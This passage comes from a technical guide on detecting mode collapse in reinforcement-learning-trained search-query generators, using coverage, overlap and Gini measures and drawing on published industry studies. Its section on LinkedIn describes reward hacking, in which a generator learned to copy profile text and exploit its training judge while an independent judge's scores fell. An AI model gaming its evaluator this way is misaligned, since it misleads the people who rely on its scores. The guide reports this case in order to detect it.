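The count of unique queries stays at 100 throughout. The number of products falls from 240 to 30, which exposes the collapse, but then ten bad queries raise it almost to its original level. The last column is the more reliable measure:

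relevant coverage = different relevant products reached / relevant products that could be reached

The denominator here is 480, assuming all the retrievable shoes are relevant. An independent judge must decide whether each product suits the original input, not the generated query. A tent matches the query "two-person tent" but doesn't belong on a page of running shoes. The judge needs to label each product-category pair only once, and the shop can reuse the labels at every later checkpoint. Judging products against shopper profiles instead requires up to ten times as many labels.

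An evaluation at eBay shows the difference between raw and relevant coverage. In *LESER*, Zhang, Mandal and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to expand vague searches, rewarding it for the relevance of the results and the number of items retrieved. On 10,000 real queries, the expansions found at least one new item for 72.8% of queries and raised the average relevance of the top 100 results for 32.4%. At least 40% of queries therefore gained items without an increase in average relevance. The new items may have been as good as the old ones, but the retrieval metric does not check the relevance of each one, so it does not show that they are additional relevant items, as the paper describes them.

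### Overlap between result lists

Coverage gives one number for all the lists together. To find out which queries duplicate one another, the shop can compare the lists in pairs. The Jaccard overlap of two lists is the number of products they share divided by the number of different products in both:

J(q_i, q_j) = |R(q_i) ∩ R(q_j)| / |R(q_i) ∪ R(q_j)|

Two lists of 20 products that share ten have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. Averaged over all pairs of queries, the overlap is about 0.06 for the eight needs in the example and 0.85 for the paraphrases. The shop can compute this average twice, once with repeated queries included and once with duplicates removed. If overlap is high only when repeats are included, the generator is repeating its text. If it is high in both cases, different queries are returning the same products.

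*CACO* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to recommenders that generate queries as vectors rather than text. For each user, the generator samples 20 vectors, and each vector retrieves its 20 nearest items, so the queries can reach at most 400 different items. The generator draws the vectors independently, so many of them land close together. For one user in a sports-goods dataset, more than ten of the vectors retrieved identical items, and all 20 together reached only 104 different items.

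They then trained a small network to adjust the 20 vectors together, with a reward for adding items the other vectors had missed. For the same user, overlap fell from 0.306 to 0.048 and the number of different items rose to 232, including the one the user chose next. Across four datasets, average overlap fell by between 53% and 65%. On eight public datasets, the share of users whose next item was among the candidates rose by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points with the same budget.

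A further experiment in the same paper shows that lowering overlap does not always improve retrieval. A simple algorithm chose 20 vectors from a pool of 200 to cover as many different items as possible. With one generator on a dataset of video games, overlap fell from 0.019 to almost zero, but the share of users whose next item was retrieved also fell, from 31.6% to 22.5%. When the algorithm weighted each item by how many of the 200 vectors had retrieved it, that share rose to 41.3%. Across 30 combinations of generator and dataset, weighting items by frequency always did better than choosing vectors at random, while counting all items equally did worse than random in ten.

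This is good evidence that raw coverage can reward irrelevant items. A shop without an independent judge could weight items by how often the reference model retrieved them, as a rough guide to relevance, but it would then undervalue good products that the reference model rarely found. The overlap here arose from independent sampling, whereas the shop is concerned about overlap caused by training on a relevance score.

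### How evenly products appear

Coverage counts a product once whether it appears in one list or in all 160. It therefore has the same weakness as the plain count of unique queries, and the remedy is similar. The Gini coefficient takes the number of appearances into account. Sort the M reachable products by how many lists they appear in, from x₁ for the fewest to x_M for the most. Then

G = Σ (2i − M − 1)·x_i / (M·Σ x_i)

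where both sums run from i = 1 to M. Products that never appear have to stay in the calculation with a count of zero. Otherwise, a generator that returns the same 20 shoes every time would have a G of 0, the value for a perfectly even spread.

Suppose two checkpoints each reach 240 of the 480 shoes, so both have 50% coverage. At one, the 3,200 places are spread evenly over the 240 shoes. At the other, 138 of the 160 queries return the same 20 shoes, and the remaining 22 together return each of the other 220 shoes twice. This concentration is roughly what would occur at β = 0.05 in the earlier ten-query example, where the best query took 86% of the probability. G is 0.50 at the even checkpoint and 0.89 at the concentrated one.

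The shop can also apply rarefaction to whole result lists to estimate how many products a random 16 of the 160 queries would reach. The estimate is about 185 for the even checkpoint and 62 for the concentrated one. This count may be easier to explain to a colleague than a Gini coefficient, and it is closer to what a page built from a few queries would display.

### Redundant rewrites at Taobao

*LEAPS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of query redundancy in a working shop, Taobao. It describes a system for long requests, such as one for a men's linen blazer at 500 to 800 yuan, suitable for a beach wedding and not plain black. A conventional search engine often finds nothing that matches every condition, so LEAPS uses one language model, the expander, to write several simpler queries. The existing search engine runs them, and a second language model, the verifier,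 removes products that do not suit the original request.

The expander was trained in three stages. It first learned from pairs of colloquial requests and standard queries, which the team built backwards from product titles. In the second stage, the team split each request into a product and its attributes, tried every combination of attributes as a query, and used the verifier to measure what share of each query's results was relevant. The expander then learned to imitate the four best queries for each request. After this stage, it concentrated on its most probable outputs and generated redundant queries.

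The selection rule may have contributed to the redundancy. It scored each query separately, so the four best-scoring queries could all return nearly the same relevant products. The preferred lists at Baidu had a similar problem, with near-duplicates in the training examples. If Taobao's training examples were also redundant, the expander narrowed partly because it imitated them, not only as a side effect of optimisation.

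The third stage used GRPO, with groups of eight and β = 0.04, and scored the whole set of queries at once:

reward = |different relevant products| / N, with N = 100

N is the retrieval budget for one request, so the reward is relevant coverage as a fraction of that budget. Suppose N is 100 and four queries return 25 products each. If all four return the same 25 relevant products, the reward is 0.25. If each returns 25 different relevant products, it is 1. If the products are all different but only ten in each list are relevant, it is 0.40. The reward therefore falls when the expander repeats a query or goes off topic.

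This type of reward depends on the accuracy of the verifier's labels. On 5,000 pairs of requests and products, the verifier agreed with trained annotators about 95% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88 overall and fell from 0.91 on the simplest requests to 0.82 on those with four or more conditions. Wang and colleagues also repeated the third stage on 1,000 requests with human labels in place of the verifier's. The resulting system had an F1 score of 0.82 for its top 20 products, compared with 0.81 for the normal version, so the verifier's mistakes evidently did little damage to the reward.

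To find out what each part contributed, they removed one at a time and had people judge the results. Precision is the share of returned products that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant products returned:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Without the coverage reward stage | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Without the imitation of the best queries | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
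| Expander without verifier | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Verifier without expander | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Recall fell ten points without the coverage stage, which fits their explanation that the queries became near-copies of one another. The evidence is indirect because they report neither the overlap between result lists nor the number of different queries. They also did not compare the coverage reward with reinforcement learning on ordinary relevance, so part of the gain could come from the additional training rather than the form of the reward. Without the verifier, the expander had the highest recall in the table, but more than half of the products were irrelevant, which again shows why raw reach is not enough.

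In July 2025, a one-month experiment on live traffic compared LEAPS with Taobao's default search. The share of requests with at least ten relevant products rose from 77.0% to 91.4%, the click-through rate from 9.4% to 11.9%, and clicks per session from 0.82 to 1.18. These large gains came from the expander and verifier together, and the experiment did not include a version with an expander that produced redundant queries.

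### Earlier work at Bing and Amazon

The closest thing to a direct observation of mode collapse in a query generator comes from *Diversity driven Query Rewriting in Search Advertising* (Mohankumar, Begwani and Singh, 2021). They trained a model for Microsoft's search engine Bing to rewrite searches as keywords that advertisers have bid on. Its reward came from a second model trained to predict human ratings of rewrites. Under standard reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in the objective, the entropy of the rewriting model's output kept falling until it was very low. They report that coverage deteriorated significantly as a result, but they give no figures for coverage, so the paper doesn't show whether entropy fell first.

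Their alternative method, CLOVER, generates 20 different rewrites for each search during training and adds up their rewards. To evaluate it, they counted only rewrites that were real advertising keywords, passed two quality thresholds and were missing from Bing's existing table. CLOVER found 3.13 such keywords per search. The best version without reinforcement learning found 3.84, but 2.16 of CLOVER's were keywords that none of the three other methods found. The shop could count the same way if its category pages already show products from ordinary search, since a generated query is useful there only for the products it adds.

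CLOVER's offline quality scores came from the same model that supplied its reward, so they are weak evidence of quality. The live experiment is more convincing because people labelled the matches. Clicks rose by an average of 12.8%, and the measured rate of bad matches fell by 14.0%.

Amazon researchers made product coverage part of the reward. In *RLQR*, the method that Agrawal, Merugu and Sembium (2023), in *Enhancing E-commerce Product Search through Reinforcement Learning-Powered Query Reformulation*, describe, the reward for a rewrite is

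relevance to the original query × number of products the rewrite returns

provided that the relevance is between 0.5 and 0.95, and zero otherwise. Training adds up the rewards of all rewrites for a query, so two rewrites that return the same products both get full credit. The upper limit of 0.95 stops the model from simply copying the original query, and a decoding method that favours varied text keeps the rewrites apart. Neither measure guarantees different products. Agrawal and colleagues accepted this in exchange for simpler and faster training.

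They also avoided running a retriever during training by using search logs to look up how many different products each query had shown. This takes little compute, but it works only for queries in the logs. It could also favour common queries, which have had more opportunities to show different products.

A model without reinforcement learning reached 2,820 relevant products per query with ordinary beam search and 3,327 with the more varied decoding. CLOVER reached 3,478 and RLQR 3,626. RLQR reached 9% more products than varied decoding alone, but the share of distinct words in its rewrites barely changed, from 0.463 to 0.469, so that share would have been a poor indicator of the gain in products.

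### When training widens the search

Reinforcement learning can also increase the number of different items a model finds, even when the reward is not based on variety. *KARL* (2026), a paper from Databricks, trained a language model to answer difficult questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents, with a reward based on its answers. After two rounds of training, the model retrieved 37% more distinct documents on questions that combine several clues about one person or thing, and 8% more on biomedical questions. The comparison capped searches at 160 for the first type of question and 5 for the second, so longer sessions do not explain the increase.

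The task probably explains the difference from Bing. A good answer may need several documents, and the original model often wasted searches by repeating the same patterns. Repeating an unsuccessful search does not increase a reward that depends on the final answer. If the shop rewarded each query separately for its relevance, repetition would not reduce the reward.

The count in *KARL* also measures variety within one search session. If the trained model ran the same varied sequence of searches every time it saw a question, each session would look diverse, but repeated attempts would add nothing new. The result is a counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning always narrows a search, but it does not rule out collapse across repeated attempts at the same input, which the shop's repeated sampling would detect.

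In the same paper, the trained models sometimes answered correctly without retrieving any of the documents that the benchmark lists as necessary. The researchers inspected these cases and found that the models had used other relevant documents that were missing from the list. Relevant coverage would likewise omit good products that a generator finds outside the shop's labelled set, so the judge should label new products as they appear.

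Coverage and embedding spread can also move in opposite directions. In *Efficient, Property-Aligned Fan-Out Retrieval via RL-Compiled Diffusion*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to split a broad fashion request into several searches. The reward was the share of a reference outfit's items that the searches retrieved from a fixed index. For one model, training raised that share from 10.1% to 20.9% but reduced the variety of the searches, measured by a normalised Vendi Score, from 46.4 to 27.5. The shop could build a similar reference set from its customers' purchases, although these would reflect what the site had already shown them.

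### What else can change coverage

Popular products can dominate the results whatever queries the generator writes. If the retriever favours items that sell well, the same ten best-sellers might appear in almost every running-shoe list, so that only half of the places depend on the query. Coverage will then be low and G high even for varied queries. The shop can check for this by running an equal number of its real search queries through the retriever and computing the same measures. If the real queries also give a G of 0.8, a value of 0.8 for the generator is little evidence of mode collapse. A retriever that continues to learn from clicks can become more concentrated over time, which is another reason to freeze it.

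Stock changes affect both parts of the coverage ratio. If the shop adds 60 running shoes in spring and drops 90 old models, coverage can rise or fall without any change in the generator. The shop has stored its raw queries, so it can run the queries from every checkpoint against the same saved index. Similarly, *KARL* used fixed document collections to exclude variation from live web content and search engines. A separate run against the current index shows what shoppers would get today, but the shop should not combine the two sets of results into one trend.

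A large k can hide a complete collapse. If the generator always writes "running shoes", it reaches 4% of the 480 shoes at k = 20, 21% at k = 100, and all of them if k is 480 and the retriever ranks every shoe. The vector generators in *CACO* showed that retrieving more items can compensate for overlap. On an industrial dataset, the original vectors needed 200 items each to include the user's next item 20% of the time, while the coordinated ones needed 32. The natural value of k is the number of products that shoppers see. Repeating the calculation at half that value would show whether the result depends heavily on k.

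The hardest case is a retriever that returns the same products for queries with different meanings. An encoder that cannot separate "stability running shoes" from "neutral running shoes" will produce nearly identical lists for both, so coverage will be low even though the generator has covered both needs. The shop can test for this with a few hand-written queries for each of eight known needs. If the lists for different needs overlap almost completely, the retriever is limiting coverage, and more varied queries will not help until the shop improves it.

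A sensitive retriever can also raise coverage without meeting any new need, since it may return different shoes for "trail shoes men" and "men trail shoes". Running the stored queries through both a keyword retriever and an embedding retriever helps separate the retriever's effects from a change in the generator. If relevant coverage falls under both, the queries have probably narrowed. If it falls under only one, the shop should read the queries and their results before concluding that the generator has changed. The embedding retriever should use a different encoder from the one that measures embedding spread, because a flaw in a shared encoder could distort both measures.

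## Reading diversity alongside a rising relevance score

Suppose the relevance score for running shoes rises from 0.65 to 0.86 during training, while the effective number of queries falls from 18 to 6. The generator may have stopped writing poor queries such as "running red" or "shoes bicycle", which would not harm the shop. It may instead have stopped writing good queries for wide feet or wet trails. Either change could raise the score and lower diversity, so the shop needs more evidence to distinguish the removal of poor queries from mode collapse.

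### Patterns across the three measures

Comparing the measures with each other provides some of that evidence, because they respond to different changes. In every row of this table, the relevance score is rising:

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Unique queries down, coverage steady | The generator has merged paraphrases that returned the same products | Run the missing queries through the retriever and count the relevant products they would add |
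| Unique queries steady, spread and coverage down | The generator is rewording queries for a few needs | Have a judge model assign the queries to the fixed list of needs |
| All three down | Mode collapse, unless most of the lost queries were poor | Recompute all three among good queries only |
| All three up, independent judge's score down | The generator is producing noise or copying its input | Read the lowest-scored queries and check their length and their overlap with the input |

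A steady lexical diversity score is weak evidence that generated queries still cover what users want. Liu, Ma and colleagues (*Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment*, 2026) trained a model at Alibaba to suggest follow-up queries to users of an AI assistant. Part of the model's reward was for covering a list of things the user might want next. When they removed that part, Self-BLEU, which measures how much the suggestions share word sequences, barely changed. It was 0.0461 instead of 0.0470, where lower means more varied. But the suggestions covered only 71% of users' likely intents, according to human annotators, instead of 91%.

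These figures come from two separate training runs, not two checkpoints of one run. Even the weaker run covered more intents than the 54% the model covered before reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore shows that Self-BLEU can miss a difference in intent coverage, but it does not show a collapse.

Coverage in the last row of the table means raw coverage; relevant coverage would probably fall. More varied queries can also be a sign that the generator is uncertain. *Learning Diverse Document Representations with Deep Query Interactions for Dense Retrieval* (2022), a study of queries generated from documents, found that retrieval was worse for documents whose queries varied more, and suggests that a generator varies its output more when it can't identify the right query. Gospodinov, MacAvaney and Macdonald (2023), in *Doc2Query--*, argue that queries containing content that isn't in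 the document harm retrieval and inflate the search index.

### How LinkedIn's generator exploited its judge

A relevance score can also rise because the generator has learned to exploit a weakness in the judge. In reward over-optimisation, as this is called, the training score keeps improving after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

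*Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the job site LinkedIn that reads a member's profile and writes a short job search. The query should also suit other people with the same qualifications, so it must leave out employers' names, dates and other personal details. During training, a judge model with 8 billion parameters graded each query on a scale from −1 to 1. An independent judge, a 70-billion-parameter model from a different family, used a stricter rubric to grade queries for 1,000 profiles from countries outside the training data.

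One version of the training included a rule against copying. If a query contained six consecutive words from the profile, or a date range from it, the rule set the reward to −1 without consulting the judge. The results were:

| Version | Training judge | Independent judge | Average query length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.282 | 0.595 | 14 characters |
| GRPO without the copying rule | 0.374 | 0.559 | 17 characters |
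| GRPO with the copying rule | 0.548 | 0.706 | 17 characters |
| GRPO with a simpler rubric | −0.815 | −0.646 | 106 characters |

Without the rule, the training judge's score rose by 0.092 while the independent judge's fell by 0.036. A team that relied on the training judge would have deployed a generator no better than the one it started with, and perhaps slightly worse. The evidence for a decline is thin because the fall only slightly exceeds 0.03, the largest difference that Liu, Liu and colleagues treat as a tie.

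With the rule, both scores rose, but the training judge's score rose 2.4 times as much as the independent judge's (0.265 compared with 0.111). Part of this gap comes from the different rubrics and part from the different judge models, and the paper does not separate the two effects. The independent judge's score also had less room to rise. If both scales end at 1, the training judge's score covered 37% of its remaining distance to 1 and the independent judge's covered 27%, which is a much smaller gap.

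The simpler rubric did not penalise copying, and the generator learned to copy from profiles. Its queries grew to 106 characters on average, about six times the length of the others. Both judges gave these queries very low scores, but the judges used the newer rubrics. The paper doesn't report the generator's score during training.

It is less clear that copying explains the difference the rule made. Six words usually take 30 characters or more, but queries averaged 17 characters with or without the rule, so long copied passages must have been rare in both versions. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the training judge occasionally gave a copied query a high score and that GRPO amplified it by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Two other algorithms, RLOO and REINFORCE++, reached 0.688 and 0.702 on the independent judge without the rule. These scores fit that explanation, but the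 paper reports no repeated runs, so chance could account for some of the difference.

The study does not measure diversity, but copying could probably raise it, because different profiles contain different text. Suppose the shop's ten running-shoe profiles all yield the same eight queries at first. The generator then starts copying phrases from the profiles, such as "trains for marathons, wide feet". Each profile now has its own queries, so the category has more unique queries and a wider embedding spread. The copied phrases may also retrieve different products, which would raise raw coverage. The test for template collapse would also give a good result, because each query is easy to trace back to its profile.

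If the generator always copied the same line of a profile, the count within that profile would drop to one, revealing the problem. If it copied a different line each time, that count would stay high too. The shop can test for copying directly by finding the longest sequence of words that each query shares with its input. Some overlap is natural, since most running-shoe queries contain "running shoes", so the shop should compare the lengths of these sequences with those for the reference model's queries.

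The shop also has to work out how independent its second judge is. At Alibaba, one language model graded queries during training and was also one of three models that graded them afterwards, with a similar rubric. Liu, Ma and colleagues therefore rely mainly on live clicks and people's side-by-side comparisons. A second judge that shares either the model or the rubric with the first would also share that model's biases or that rubric's gaps. A few hundred human labels would help the shop check for both.

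### One invented example

The shop can distinguish pruning from collapse more directly with three tests, all of which should use the independent judge's scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generator writes 20 queries for running shoes before training. Eight are good, each for a different need, and 12 are poor. The training judge scores "cushioned marathon shoes" slightly higher than the other good queries, but the independent judge gives all eight the same score.

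| Queries | Independent judge's score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cushioned marathon shoes" | 0.9 | 8% | 60% |
| Seven other good queries | 0.9 each | 8% each | 4% each |
| Twelve poor queries | 0.2 each | 3% each | 0.5% each |
| Two new good queries | 0.9 each | 0% | 3% each |

Mean relevance rises from 0.648 to 0.858 and the effective number falls from 17.8 to 5.7. Good queries made up 64% of the output before training and 94% after it, so some of the lost diversity came from bad queries. But the generator has also started to write one good query much more often than the others.

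### Diversity above a relevance floor

The shop removes the effect of poor queries by setting a relevance floor, say 0.5, and recomputing diversity among the queries that score above it. The reference model has eight equally frequent good queries, so its effective number is 8. The trained model has ten good queries, but one of them accounts for 64% of the good output, so its effective number is about 4.2. The generator has lost nearly half its useful variety, compared with 68% when poor queries are included.

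Counting the different good queries in a fixed sample gives a more favourable result. In 16 samples, the reference model produces an average of 5.9 different good queries and the trained model 5.1. The trained model repeats itself more, but fewer of its samples are poor queries. If training had removed poor queries and kept the good ones equally frequent, the count would have risen to 6.9.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point out this problem with counting correct answers: the count can rise simply because a model is right more often. They propose a measure that depends only on how the correct answers are distributed. If g(q) is query q's share of the good queries, then

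variety among good queries = 1 − Σ g(q)²

This is the probability that two randomly chosen good queries differ, or 1 minus their collision probability. In the example, it falls from 0.875 to 0.58. The measure is undefined when a sample contains no good queries and is unreliable when it contains only a few.

They tested it on problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that no two neighbouring points share a colour. A program checked each answer and identified which solution it was, so the measurement required no judge model or text encoder. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three reinforcement learning methods on five types of problem. Variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The number of programming problems that the model solved in more than one way dropped from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

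Preference-trained models can be less varied than their predecessors but still produce more useful variety. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. They treated a program as valid if it ran without errors, and two programs as equivalent if they gave the same outputs on every test. Models trained on preferences were less diverse by embedding distance than models trained only to imitate examples, but they scored higher on a diversity measure that gave credit only for valid programs. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models also had more duplicates. They scored higher because they produced enough additional valid programs to outweigh the repetition.

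Which version matters depends on how the shop uses the queries. If it samples 16 queries and discards the poor ones, it should count the distinct good queries that remain. If it can keep sampling until the page is full, the distribution of the good queries matters more, because poor ones only add computing time. The shop can also count good products rather than good queries, which gives the relevant coverage that Wang and colleagues used as a reward at Taobao.

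Shypula and colleagues' pairwise formula for programs would be a poor choice for the shop because it counts any pair with one valid and one invalid program as different. If 16 of the 32 programs are valid and identical, 256 of the 496 pairs mix valid with invalid, so the formula gives 0.52 for a model with only one distinct working program. Their formula for stories avoids this problem by multiplying the distance between two texts by the quality of both.

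Comparing only good queries is equivalent to comparing the trained model with a filtered reference, which is the reference model with its poor queries removed and the relative frequencies of the rest unchanged. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) propose this distribution as the ideal target for training with a pass/fail score. They prove that the best solution under a KL penalty approaches it as β shrinks towards zero, which follows from the earlier closed form. With a pass/fail score, the optimum therefore does not narrow the range of passing queries, so any narrowing among them comes from how training approaches the optimum.

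In the example, the filtered reference has a relevance of 0.90 and an effective number of 8, so it beats the trained model on both. The shop could produce it by sampling from the reference model and discarding 36% of the output, which would take about 1.6 samples per query kept. The shop would need a different judge to evaluate the result, since the judge used for filtering is no longer independent.

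The floor has to be low enough to reject only queries the shop would not use. If some good queries score 0.88 and others 0.90, a floor of 0.89 would reject the first group over a trivial difference in the judge's scores, and the needs those queries cover could appear to be lost. Of 160 queries, about 102 would pass before training and 150 after, so the shop should also apply rarefaction before comparing the two samples.

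Judging errors can also bias the comparison, because they matter more for the model with more poor queries. If the independent judge mistakenly passes one of the 12 poor queries, the reference model's effective number rises from 8 to 8.8, while the trained model's rises only from 4.2 to 4.4. This makes the loss look slightly larger than it is.

### A reference model with the same relevance

Lowering a model's sampling temperature usually makes its output less varied and often more relevant, without any training. The shop can use this to find out whether the loss of diversity was a reasonable price for the gain in relevance:

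1. Sample from the reference model at several lower temperatures.
2. Have the independent judge score each set of queries.
3. Find the temperature at which mean relevance matches the trained model's.
4. Compare the diversity of the two models at that point.

In the invented example, we can treat each query as a single token. The reference model reaches a relevance of 0.858 at a temperature of about 0.31, where its effective number is 10.3, compared with 5.7 for the trained model. Changing only the temperature would have produced the same gain in relevance and kept nearly twice as much variety.

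The idea comes from earlier work on text generation. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) proposed sampling every model at a range of temperatures and plotting quality against diversity. Ordinary language models beat newer, adversarially trained models everywhere on the plot. A comparison at one temperature could have hidden this, since one model might look better on quality and the other on diversity.

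A good result on this test does not rule out collapse, because a low temperature removes rare good queries along with poor ones. In the example, all eight good queries were equally likely at the start. Suppose instead that the reference model wrote "cushioned marathon shoes" 15% of the time and the other seven good queries 7% each. It would reach the same relevance at a temperature of about 0.34, but that query would make up 53% of the output and the effective number would be 6.1. The trained model's 5.7 would look almost normal beside that, but the shop would still have lost much of its variety, and the relevance floor would reveal the loss.

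Sometimes no temperature produces a match. Lowering the temperature may even reduce relevance if the reference model's most probable query is poor. When no temperature works, training has achieved something that a change in sampling could not, and the shop should compare the trained model with the filtered reference instead.

Another option is to raise the trained model's temperature until its diversity matches the reference model's, and then compare relevance. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this approach on mathematics models. On one test, raising the trained model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased its entropy from 0.22 to 0.47, close to the base model's. This approach doesn't always work. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a study of language models playing games, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 and then to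 1.3 increased the variety of a base model's moves each time, but hardly changed the variety of a fine-tuned version's moves. Lowering the reference model's temperature is therefore safer.

Two models can have the same entropy and still write different things. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that a language model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data, and at that temperature its text was lower in quality than the data. Likewise, two query generators with equal relevance and diversity may serve different needs, so the shop should still compare lists of the needs they cover.

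### Old queries and new ones

Relevance can rise because the generator writes good old queries more often or because it has learned to write new ones. To separate these gains, the shop labels each of the trained model's queries as old if the reference model could produce it and new otherwise. The gain in relevance is then

gain = s_old·(r_old − r_ref) + s_new·(r_new − r_ref)

where s_old and s_new are the shares of old and new queries in the trained model's output, r_old and r_new are their mean scores, and r_ref is the reference model's mean score. Subtracting r_ref credits new queries only for how far they exceed what the reference model already achieved.

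In the example, old queries make up 94% of the trained model's output, with a mean score of 0.855, and new queries make up 6%, with a mean score of 0.9. The gain is

0.94 × (0.855 − 0.648) + 0.06 × (0.9 − 0.648) = 0.195 + 0.015 = 0.210

About 93% of the gain therefore came from moving probability between queries that the reference model already wrote.

That result alone does not indicate collapse, because dropping poor queries also moves probability between old ones. To check how much the concentration on one query contributed to relevance, the shop can recalculate with the probability of the old good queries spread evenly again. Each of the eight would then have 11%. Relevance would stay at 0.858, since they all have the same score, but the effective number would rise from 5.7 to 11.8. Writing "cushioned marathon shoes" 60% of the time therefore added nothing to relevance, and the entire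 gain came from having fewer poor queries and two new ones.

A query that is not new can still be missing from the reference model's sample by chance. If its probability is 1%, it will be missing from one in five samples of 160 queries. The shop has the reference model's weights, so it can compute each query's probability directly and call a query new only if that probability is below a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000.

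The limit also depends on the sampling settings. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), when both models were sampled at a single temperature, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than its base model. Combining samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.4 raised the base model's success rate to match the trained model's. Some abilities that appear new may therefore be present in the reference model but show only at other settings.

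#### Preserved, gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, used a simpler version of this split for reasoning problems. They gave a trained model and its base model the same number of attempts at each question, then counted the questions solved by both, only the trained model, only the base model, or neither. In one comparison, both models solved 2,388 questions, the trained model gained 48 and lost 175, and neither solved 793. Losses exceeded gains in all eight comparisons, although often by only a few questions.

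Two of their tasks show that similar proportional gains in single-attempt success can have different consequences. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the success rate of a single attempt from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts per question, the base and trained models both solved every question, so training had made the model far more reliable without losing any questions. On a task about counting legs, training raised the single-attempt rate from 4% to 28%, but after 1,024 attempts per question the base model had solved 40% of the questions and the trained model 30%.

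The shop could count needs instead of questions, but with 160 samples it would probably notice a loss too late. In the invented example, the trained model still gives each of the reference model's eight good queries a probability of at least 4%, so all eight would almost certainly appear in its sample, along with the two new ones. The shop would record eight needs preserved, two gained and none lost, although useful variety has nearly halved. Wu and colleagues' method detects options that have become almost unreachable, while the relevance floor also detects options that are becoming rare.

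Random variation can also look like change. If the shop sampled the same model twice, it would record about 16% of the needs that have a 1% chance of appearing in each query as gained, and another 16% as lost. Comparing two samples from the reference model shows how many gains and losses to expect by chance.

Another version uses short word sequences. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) measures the share of sequences in a model's current output that appeared in its earlier correct outputs, and the share that had never appeared before. During training, the first share grew and the second shrank. Some of this trend is automatic, because the stock of earlier outputs keeps growing. Comparing each checkpoint with one fixed sample from the reference model would avoid this problem.

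### Walmart's product queries

At Walmart, relevance rose substantially while variety fell only slightly. *Query Generation with Direct Preference Optimization for Document Expansion in E-commerce Search* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write queries that shoppers might use to find a product. The search engine adds new words from these queries to the product's entry in the index, a technique called document expansion. A shopper can then find a children's watch by searching for "smart watch" even if the seller never used the word "smart".

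The model first learned from about four-fifths of a dataset of 64 million pairs of products and queries. For the next stage, a relevance model sorted the model's own queries into exact matches, substitutes and irrelevant ones. DPO then used an exact match as the preferred query and an irrelevant one as the rejected query. People judged the top five queries for each of 1,000 products:

| Version | Change in exact matches | Change in irrelevant queries | New words per product |
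|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 6.0 |
| Before DPO, with a relevance filter | +1.5% | −15.2% | 5.8 |
| After DPO | +8.1% | −49.9% | 5.0 |
| After DPO, with a relevance filter | +9.6% | −64.5% | 4.9 |

The number of new words, meaning those missing from the product's title, fell from 6.0 to 5.0, a loss of one in six. Li, Liu and colleagues describe the number as relatively stable and conclude that diversity did not suffer, but that description is generous. The count also includes irrelevant words. Before DPO, the model's queries for a drinking bowl for pigeons and parrots included "pig" and "dog". If most of the lost words were irrelevant, the number of useful new words may have stayed the same or risen. The paper doesn't give a count of only the relevant new words, which would settle the question.

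The same product shows why a person should read some of the queries. Before DPO, two of the five correctly mentioned pigeons. Afterwards none did, and two of the five, "pet auto feeder waterer" and "auto pet feeder waterer", contained the same four words in a different order. The missing "pigeon" does no harm here because the title already contains it, but on a category page the shop would have had a paraphrase in place of a useful query. Because the model used beam search, a count of unique raw queries would have been five both before and after DPO.

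In a two-week live experiment, the DPO model with its filter increased by 0.36% the share of search sessions in which shoppers added something to their carts, compared with the existing system. People also rated the top search results as slightly more relevant. These results make a harmful collapse unlikely, although they don't separate the effect of DPO from that of the filter. Li, Liu and colleagues report that when other researchers had earlier tried to replace filtering with reinforcement learning, the queries were less varied and retrieval was worse.

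## Setting an alarm and testing how early it warns

A diversity measure gives early warning only if it falls long enough before harm to the shop for engineers to act, and does not fall in runs that turn out well. The shop therefore has to define harm before it sets an alarm limit.

### What the warning has to precede

The harm could be a fall in the independent judge's score, in relevant coverage, or in shoppers' clicks and purchases. The judge's average score is the easiest to compute, but it may never fall. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that metrics that score outputs one at a time can't detect mode collapse, because collapsed outputs do well on them. A generator that writes "best cushioned running shoes" every time could keep a near-perfect score. Clicks and purchases matter most, but the data take weeks to arrive and exist only for checkpoints used on the live site. Relevant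 coverage is probably the best default, because the shop can compute it offline for every checkpoint and it falls when good products disappear from the results.

The shop might define the start of harm as the first of two consecutive checkpoints where relevant coverage is at least 20% below its best earlier value in the run. If the alarm sounds at step 500 and harm begins at step 800, the lead time is 300 training steps. A false alarm is an alarm in a run where no harm follows. A missed collapse is harm with no alarm before it, even if one sounds later. The shop should train all its test runs for the same number of steps, because a run that stops at step 1,000 might have collapsed at step 1,200.

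Lead time matters because collapse becomes harder to reverse as it proceeds. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that as a correct solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in the training samples and its expected contribution to the gradient approach zero.

### From normal variation to a limit

To separate a real decline from noise, the shop needs to know how much each measure varies when nothing is wrong:

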